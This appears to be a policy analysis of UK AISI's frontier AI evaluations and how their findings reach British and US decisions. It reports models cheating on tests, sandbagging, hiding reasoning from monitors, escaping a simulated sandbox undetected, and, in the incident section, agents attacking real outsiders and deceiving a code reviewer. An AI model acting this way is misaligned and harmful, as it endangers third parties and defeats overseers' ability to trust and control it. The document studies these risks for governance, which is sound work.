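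AISI therefore built a cyber range (a simulated network for models to attack) called The Last Ones. In its scenario, an attacker has already got into a small company's network and wants to control all of it. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and estimated that humans would need 20 hours to finish.

The testers told Mythos Preview to attack and allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit capped how long it could work. The model was still making progress as it approached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

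A model may act differently each time it attempts the same task, so AISI gave Mythos Preview 10 attempts. AISI runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, its own free software, which lets testers repeat a test, score each attempt and keep a detailed log of what the model did.

Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of the 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average makes this lead look more consistent than it was, because most of it came from the three complete attempts. Those account for 96 of about 220 steps, and the other seven attempts averaged only about 18.

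AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because the test range had no security staff or defensive software and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Mythos Preview failed to complete another range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so its failure provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which solved Cooling Tower in three of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in six (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

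### What 10 attempts can show

Suppose a model fails a task in all 10 attempts. It may be unable to do the task, or it may succeed occasionally but not in these 10 attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 10 failures in a row is (1 − p)^10, which is 5 percent when p is about 26 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, the testers can rule out only success rates above about 26 percent. If the model fails all 100 of 100 attempts, they can rule out success rates above about 3 percent.

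The difference matters because an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time, an institute that tests it 10 times has a 60 percent chance of seeing no successes. A criminal who runs the same model 100 times is almost certain to succeed at least once.

Small numbers of attempts also make models hard to compare. Three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, so the improvement from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. Luck is less likely to explain the Cooling Tower result. If AISI also made 10 attempts there in April, a model with a 30 percent success rate would have had a 3 percent chance of failing all of them.

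Testers can't run every test 100 times, because a single attempt on a large range may take hours. The AI Security Institute has published a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough. But repetition reduces only the effect of chance. If testers give the model too little computing time on every attempt, its failures will be misleading however many times they repeat the test.

### Measuring the speed of progress

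AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a human would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Task length would grow almost threefold in a year at the slower pace and almost sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

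These estimates depend partly on how much computing time the testers allow. AISI's decision to raise its limits affected how fast the best models seemed to be improving. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt but GPT-4o, a much older model, only 10 million, so someone who compares only their final scores may overestimate the improvement. AISI also published each model's progress at different token counts, which lets readers compare the two at 10 million.

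AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The gap was six to 10 months through most of 2025, but open models may be no closer in ability than they were then, because task length is now doubling faster. Each gap is about one to one and a half doublings at the pace of progress at the time. Even so, the shorter gap gives governments less time to prepare for open models.

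### Zero Energy

In April, AISI warned that cyber ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models. It then built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results from the hardest range so far.

Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger security than The Last Ones. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026) explain that they designed the network around likely threats and that its security design was reviewed. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no route planted for the attacker to find, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness that the designers had missed.

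| Range | Model and date of report | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
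| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has only 11 results because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

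Twelve successes in 12 attempts rule out a true success rate below about 78 percent, by the same calculation as before. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, suggest that the range is not easy for every model, but it is already too easy to show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra.

The test had three important limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI would have to repeat the test without the error to find out how much the extra access helped the models.

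The lack of defenders may matter most. Because the models had no one to evade, Zero Energy tested skills that had improved between the two generations but left out evading detection, which had hardly changed. In September Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared the same two generations of OpenAI models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52 percent on tests of evading detection, against the older model's 51.

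Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations built different targets and neither "hardened" nor "secure" refers to a standard level of protection. An official who reads only one of the reports could misjudge how much protection good security offers.

The results bear on OpenAI's own threshold for "Critical" cyber abilities. Under its safety framework, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that its preliminary tests could not rule out this level. Zero Energy is stronger evidence for the second condition than for the first,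 since it was one simulated company and not many real systems.

### Trials with people

A cyber range can test a whole attack because the model can carry out every step itself. In biology, a person usually has to do the laboratory work, and a model that answers every question correctly may still be little help to someone with no laboratory experience. Some researchers therefore run controlled trials, in which they randomly choose who gets help from AI and compare how well the groups do.

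*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

A trial in which novices attempt the work is better evidence of what they can do than any set of exam questions, but a statistically insignificant result does not show that AI help had no effect. If help doubled the share who finished the work from 10 to 20 percent, the difference would not be statistically significant in more than half of trials with 75 people in each group.

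Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models and published their results in February 2026. Anthropic later judged that its newest model could help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. This does not contradict the trial's result, because the models were about a year apart. A regulator who wants to know whether novices benefit from today's models would need a new trial, and newer models would probably be available before it finished.

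### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that breaks the rules or falls outside the task. A model might search the internet for the answer, or attack the software that runs the test instead of the intended target. AISI does not assume that a model that cheats is trying to deceive anyone.

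All five models that AISI examined tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 attempts per model: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the differences among the OpenAI models could be due to chance, but the difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

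AISI used another AI model to search the logs for cheating and checked its accuracy against examples that people had identified. That model may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. Asking the tested models about their cheating could not replace the search, because they described it as wrong less than half the time and some seemed to have misunderstood the rules.

AISI has people read the logs of every evaluation it publishes to check that cheating has not raised the score. It wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, no model had cheated successfully in its published results. That statement does not rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

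The American centre has found the same problem. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how the centre's staff used an AI tool to search old test logs. NIST reports that they found models that had obtained the solution and models that had exploited weaknesses in the automatic scoring. People checked each successful case. The findings can't be used to rank models by honesty, because the staff had collected the logs for other purposes and different tests covered different models.

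Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, but in a hacking test, an attempt to cheat can itself show a dangerous ability. In one AISI test, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems and set off a security alert, but its score showed only that it had failed the task.

### Recognising a test and holding back

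A model may behave differently if it can tell it is in a test. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

This is a particular problem for tests of what a model tends to do. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. If the model recognised the simulation, it might have behaved better than in real life because it expected to be watched, or worse because no real person would suffer. The comparison between models is still informative, but the rate in the simulation is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

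A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Giving such a model more time or better tools may not help, because it is not trying to succeed. In December 2025 AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. The researchers tested them in an auditing game, in which investigators have to find out what is wrong with a model that others have prepared.

Cheating can produce a false success, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, can produce a false failure. The possibility of sandbagging is therefore a reason for more caution when a capable model fails at something dangerous, but no reason to doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy.

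### Reasoning that is harder to read

Testers look for cheating and sandbagging partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes while it works, but in AISI's cheating study, models frequently broke the rules without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote anything about the actions that AISI classed as cheating. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

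AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models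 do this without being asked.

In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it attempted the task, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But it refused the task 64 percent of the time, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

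These findings make both future evaluations and future products harder to trust. When a model solves a difficult task without written reasoning, testers can judge whether it did so honestly only from its actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases its warning on pre-release tests of models, so the problem already affects the models that institutes are examining.

### The incident at AISI

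In August 2026 AISI disclosed that one of its tests had affected people outside the institute. On 28 July its security team had noticed unusual data leaving a testing system during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts at the evaluation task by seven models. In 10 of them, agents acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet.

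In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive the project's reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that some attempts had nearly succeeded.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear to the agent to have no permitted solution. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in some attempts with correct instructions.

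The total of 10 in 122 combines models with very different results. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for one of the 10 attempts, out of 35, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 for the other nine, out of 43. Nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 does this, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the attempts were not independent. AISI was also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

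AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed the design of its tests and test environments. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work, with further security improvements still to come. AISI had also planned an independent review with METR.

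The new restrictions on internet access could make some test results less realistic. A human attacker can use the whole internet, so a model with limited access may appear less dangerous than it would be if a criminal used it. AISI is trying to limit this effect by controlling which connections an agent can make instead of cutting it off. It also now requires staff to justify internet access for each test.

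### What a regulator may infer from a pass or a fail

A regulator might say that a model passes a test if it shows no dangerous ability and fails if it does, though AISI itself does not grade models. A fail is usually stronger evidence than a pass, because even one success at a dangerous task proves that the model can do it under the test's conditions, provided testers have read the logs and ruled out cheating. After Zero Energy, a regulator can reasonably conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, can take over a fairly secure company network when nobody is defending it. The fastest attempt also cost little, which suggests that money would not stop many attackers.

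The regulator cannot conclude that a member of the public could do the same with the version on sale, which has safeguards. That requires a separate test of how hard the safeguards are to get past. Even the best-defended systems can be defeated by prompts produced with an automated method that AISI published in February 2026. A result with the safeguards off is also a warning about open-weight models that may reach the same level within months, because their users can remove any safeguards.

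A fail also does not show how much harm will follow. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, reports a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its release did not cause a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predicting disasters from test scores, but a weaker reason to doubt the scores themselves, because developers normally release such models with filters and criminals may take time to learn what the models can do.

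A pass shows only that this version of the model did not succeed with the tools, computing time and number of attempts it was given. Before relying on a pass, a regulator should ask whether the model was still improving when it ran out of computing time or attempts, whether the task was solvable, and whether the testers could have noticed if the model was holding back. If the answers are satisfactory, the pass may be enough for a decision about a release next week, but it is a poor basis for a year-long exemption because a newer version may soon succeed. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower only a month after AISI reported that the model could not.

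## How evidence reaches decisions in Britain

AISI cannot order anyone to act on its findings, so they have an effect only if a company, a minister, a regulator or Parliament acts on them. Developers have repaired safeguards after AISI broke through them. In November 2026 the prime minister changed the government's public position on AI, partly on AISI's advice. But Britain still has no law requiring developers to act on AISI's findings.

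### Private reports to developers

If AISI's testers get past a model's safeguards, they can privately tell the developer, who can fix the problem without waiting for a minister or a law. In September 2025, Anthropic described a case in which testers from AISI and its American counterpart had found a universal jailbreak (a general way of getting round a model's safety rules) that the company's usual detection methods missed. Anthropic wrote that it had restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking this one example.

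Some broader evidence supports this. The UK government's press release on AISI's first overview of AI progress, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI's work with companies to strengthen their safeguards may have contributed to this improvement, but companies also have their own reasons to strengthen them. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

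The developer also decides whether a weakness is worth fixing. In its November report on AI safety, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Repairing a safeguard before launch is fairly cheap and saves the company embarrassment. Delaying the launch costs much more, so a company's willingness to make repairs is weak evidence that it would agree to a delay.

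### Warnings to businesses

AISI's results can also reach the people who might be attacked. In April 2026, the month AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the government sent business leaders an open letter about AI and cyberattacks. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) links the letter to AISI's analysis of the model. At the same time, Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published a separate letter in the Financial Times urging them to raise their basic security standards.

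Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* also linked the government's letter to the test results. AISI's work therefore seems to have quickly changed what the government told businesses. The letter put no new duty on them, and it is hard to know how many improved their defences because of it.

AISI's effect on the NCSC's own advice is harder to judge. The NCSC helps AISI design its tests and has its own information about real attacks, so the two bodies would often reach the same conclusion anyway. This kind of advice also doesn't need very precise evidence. For example, a small firm should install security updates whether a model can take over its network in three out of 10 attempts or six out of 10.

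### The directors' letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter. The next day Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of House of Commons committee chairs, and then published the letter. Advice to a prime minister usually stays private, so the letter gives an unusually clear view of how AISI's work reaches him.

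Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, had asked Burnham about AI systems that improve other AI systems, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of the exchange. In the first passage Burnham read out, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

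In the second passage, the directors concluded that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to supervise and control it unless something changed, but they stressed that they were still very unsure. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes a further warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

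The directors drew on test results. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) mentions AISI's estimates of how quickly models are becoming able to do longer cyber tasks. But the directors' conclusion goes well beyond those results, because although a test can show that a model broke into a simulated network, nobody can yet test how soon AI will be able to do AI research without people. The directors gave the prime minister an expert judgement and were open about their uncertainty.

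Burnham was less cautious than the directors. After quoting the first passage, in which they had only called the matter highly uncertain, he commented that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own. Readers of the news coverage could easily have thought that AISI was surer than it was.

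### What Burnham decided

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the government's response. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
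- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the independent experts could work inside the AI companies. He also offered AISI's help to other countries.

The letter cannot have caused all of this. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter arrived. He told the Liaison Committee that his intervention came from those conversations, from AISI and from talks with other leaders. The letter was probably a written version of advice AISI had been giving for some time, and it gave him something authoritative to quote.

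The subject had become more urgent in the week before the hearing, when a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, forced services offline. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He also told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In response to the attack, he ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. He would probably have done so without the letter.

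AISI helped change the prime minister's priorities and how he talked about AI in public. The new Cabinet committee could matter more in the long run, because it gives senior ministers a regular place to discuss what AISI finds. But as of 1 December, AI companies had no new duties. Burnham had only asked them to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI.

Byrne doubted that asking would be enough. He told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that even people at the companies were becoming worried and had told him governments needed to intervene.

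### Technical standards

AISI can also influence developers by describing good practice before it becomes compulsory. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the task with the regulation of factories. Laws to protect child workers achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed inspectors, at first only four for thousands of mills.

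AISI now has more than a hundred technical experts, but Britain has no law on frontier AI for them to enforce.

That afternoon AISI published "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development". Narayan had described it in advance as an initial view of where the government wanted progress. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) described it as technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate their most advanced models. As the title suggests, AISI was proposing good practice rather than setting requirements.

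The Prime Minister's Office took this work further in November by announcing that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. AISI's ideas about good practice have therefore affected what Britain will ask other governments to discuss, but there is no comparable evidence that they have changed how a company trains a model.

Parliament could later require developers to meet a published standard, or a government department could write one into its contracts. A judge might also look at accepted good practice when deciding whether a company had been careless. All of these are easier if experts have already agreed on what good practice is.

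### Existing regulators and the criminal law

For most of AISI's existence, ministers have relied on existing regulators to control AI "at the point of use". The financial regulators, for example, oversee a bank's use of AI, and the data protection regulator oversees its use of personal information. In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark was asked about giving AISI statutory powers. In a Commons answer headed "AI Security Institute", she defended this system and did not mention the institute. Three months later, a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave much the same reply under the same heading, but praised AISI's research.

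If AISI found that a widely used model could be tricked into revealing confidential documents, the financial regulators could tell banks to stop using it for customer records, and the data protection regulator could investigate a leak. But only the developer could fix the weakness itself, and AISI's finding would not oblige the regulators to act.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of the harms that AI causes, but no single body coordinates them. It also found that developers are too free to pass their legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot a problem. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, and AISI studies little of this.

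The Straits Times reports that the Bank of England warned about risks from frontier models in the week before Burnham's appearance. The newspaper does not connect the warning with AISI's tests, so the warning shows that the Bank shares AISI's concerns, but not that AISI changed the Bank's mind.

British law has made it hard to gather evidence on AI-made images of child sexual abuse, because making or possessing such an image is a crime even for someone who only wants to check whether a model can produce it. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run these tests. The public case for the change rested mainly on evidence from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such images and had seen reports of AI-made ones more than double in a year.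 AISI works with the Home Office on this crime, but its test results do not seem to have prompted the proposal.

### The AI bill that did not appear

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It weakened this commitment soon after it won. In the King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, traces this history for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

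The government may also have promised to make AISI a statutory body. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, wrote in 2025 that ministers had committed to this in their response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for expanding the use of AI. The change would still have fallen short of the regulation in the manifesto, because Parliament could establish AISI permanently in law without giving it any right to examine a model.

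The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. It included bills on cybersecurity, health data, policing and digital identity, and Jones saw this as a sign that the government would spread its digital policy across many laws. Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, and pressure for legislation grew over the summer as AI agents caused a series of incidents.

In one of these incidents, in July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. This prompted Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, to write to Narayan. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), dated 4 September, she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules required companies to report such incidents.

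Byrne also wrote to Narayan about regulation. In a reply of 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By 12 October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". He had still not promised an AI bill, but within days the government proposed new powers over AI companies.

The timing suggests that incidents did more than evaluations to bring legislation back. AISI had been publishing alarming test results for much of the year, but no bill had followed. A likely reason is that politicians can explain an attack on a real company more easily than a score on a cyber range. AISI's work probably helped ministers see that the incidents were part of a pattern.

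### The clause in the cyber bill

The government put the new powers into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament. The bill mainly covers the security of essential services such as energy, water and health care. Elle Smith described the proposed clause in UnHerd, a comment website, and opposed the way the government had introduced it. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would allow the government to:

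- inspect AI companies anywhere in the world
- test their systems
- require them to test their own models
- impose sanctions on companies that do not comply

The bill could cover an AI developer as a critical supplier. For example, if an electricity company used a model to help run its network, the government could treat the model's developer as a supplier whose failure might disrupt an essential service. Smith thinks this could also apply to a company that released an open-weight model, if an energy company or data centre had built something on it.

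This would be the first British law to give the government a right to examine frontier models. Smith says the government would hold the powers, so ministers would presumably ask AISI to do much of the testing. AISI's evidence would then be more useful, because a company that refused access could face a penalty.

However, the link to essential services might limit the powers. If no British essential service uses a model, as was probably true of Mythos 5.1 in September, its developer seems unlikely to count as a critical supplier. The clause would also do little about a dangerous model that a company used only in its own laboratory.

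Smith's main complaint was that Parliament would have too little chance to scrutinise the clause. The government added it at the last stage where Parliament could make substantial changes, and Smith expected 26 October to be the only real opportunity to debate it. The objection is reasonable because the power is broad and new. However, MPs could also examine the power through the inquiry that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened on 13 October, when it took evidence from former AI company employees, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and AISI. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee promised to use that evidence to assess the bill's proposed protections.

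On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office said that the government "will pass" the bill, which was not yet law. The office also announced a further amendment committing the government to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. It described other parts of the bill, including a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but did not mention the power to inspect AI companies.

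### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It praised AISI's work as "invaluable" and wanted to protect the institute's access to models and talent, but found ten gaps in the system around the institute. Only some of these gaps match Burnham's guardrails or the clause that Smith described.

| What the committee says Britain lacks | Closest match in the guardrails or the clause |
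|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | None |
| Legal powers to get access to models | The clause, for developers it covers |
| Independent checks of companies' safety claims | Third guardrail |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | First guardrail, in general terms |
| Evidence of safety before release | The clause could require developers to test models |
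| Compulsory incident reporting | Second guardrail, which sets no legal duty |
| Power to restrict or stop a model's use | Sanctions under the clause, if a company does not comply |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Fourth guardrail, in general terms |
| Liability and redress | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None |

The first gap affects all the others. AISI can measure how often a model completes a cyberattack, but it cannot decide how much danger the public should accept in return for the model's benefits. The committee wants the government to make those decisions and answer to Parliament for them. Without agreed thresholds, a minister who received a worrying result from AISI would have to decide what was too dangerous while a company waited to launch its product.

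The committee also recommended five approaches that it thought would work only in combination. The government should pass targeted laws against known risks and give AI developers a legal duty to prevent harm. It should create a framework of digital rights that gives remedies to people who are harmed, and make it a crime to misuse models to cause harm. It should also seek an international convention on AI safety, because most of the leading models are developed by companies in the United States and China, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

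A duty to prevent harm would change the role of AISI's evidence the most. If a developer ignored a warning from AISI, the warning could help prove that the developer knew about a danger and failed to act. Companies would then have a strong reason to take AISI's reports seriously, but they might also become more reluctant to let AISI test their models voluntarily, so Parliament would probably have to introduce the duty together with a power to require access to models.

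### Safety rules and access to new models

The committee and Smith disagree about what regulation would do to the economy. The committee cites an OECD estimate that AI could raise growth in British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade, and argues that Britain will get the full benefit only if people and businesses trust the technology. Recent incidents have damaged that trust. Smith is more worried that developers will withhold models from a country that makes release harder, and points out that Britain depends on American and Chinese models.

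Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. The comparison partly supports her, since the EU has a binding AI law. But Britain had no such law, so frontier AI regulation cannot explain all of the delayed and withheld releases. If British rules raised the figure to the EU's level, companies would delay or withhold about four more releases in every hundred. That could be serious if one of them was the best available tool for finding flaws in software.

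The committee's argument is harder to quantify. Trust probably affects whether a hospital or bank adopts AI, but nobody knows how much a law on frontier models would increase their use of it. The stronger reason for such a law is that it might prevent serious harm, and it would have to be judged mainly on that.

The government has moved towards the committee's position without accepting all of it. Byrne told Burnham that the four guardrails echoed many of the committee's principles, and the cyber bill may give ministers some of the powers that AISI lacks. But the government has mostly presented the guardrails as a basis for international agreement, whereas the committee wants action at home in the short and medium term. Governments normally have two months to respond to a committee report, so a formal answer is due in January 2027.

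## How evidence reaches decisions in the United States

In June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw a frontier model, which the British government still has no power to do. It also persuaded a second company to limit a release. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, neither decision was based on a finding by the government's own testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI. Officials have since finished a set of rules for reviewing new models but have kept them secret.

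### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began drafting an executive order in response. An early draft gave the government 90 days with a new model. According to PPC Land, President Trump put off signing it after people in the technology industry objected, including David Sacks, an investor who had advised the White House on AI. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

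The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a classified set of tests for cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing models. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", such as banks or utilities that want to find flaws in their own systems early. Because the 30-day limit applies to this early release, the public may have to wait longer.

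| Step | Who is responsible under the order |
|---|---|
| Design the classified tests | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting NIST and White House officials |
| Decide whether a model is covered | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| Examine a covered model before release | "The Federal Government"; no agency named |
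| Choose trusted partners | The developer and the government together |
| Decide on general release | Nobody named, so formally the developer |

The order does not name the testing centre and requires only that NIST, its parent agency, be consulted. But Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, many of which the centre had been doing under its agreements with the companies. The centre therefore probably still does some of the testing, while the NSA's director decides which models matter.

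Only cyber abilities count towards the threshold. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking might not be covered, although the centre also studies biological weapons.

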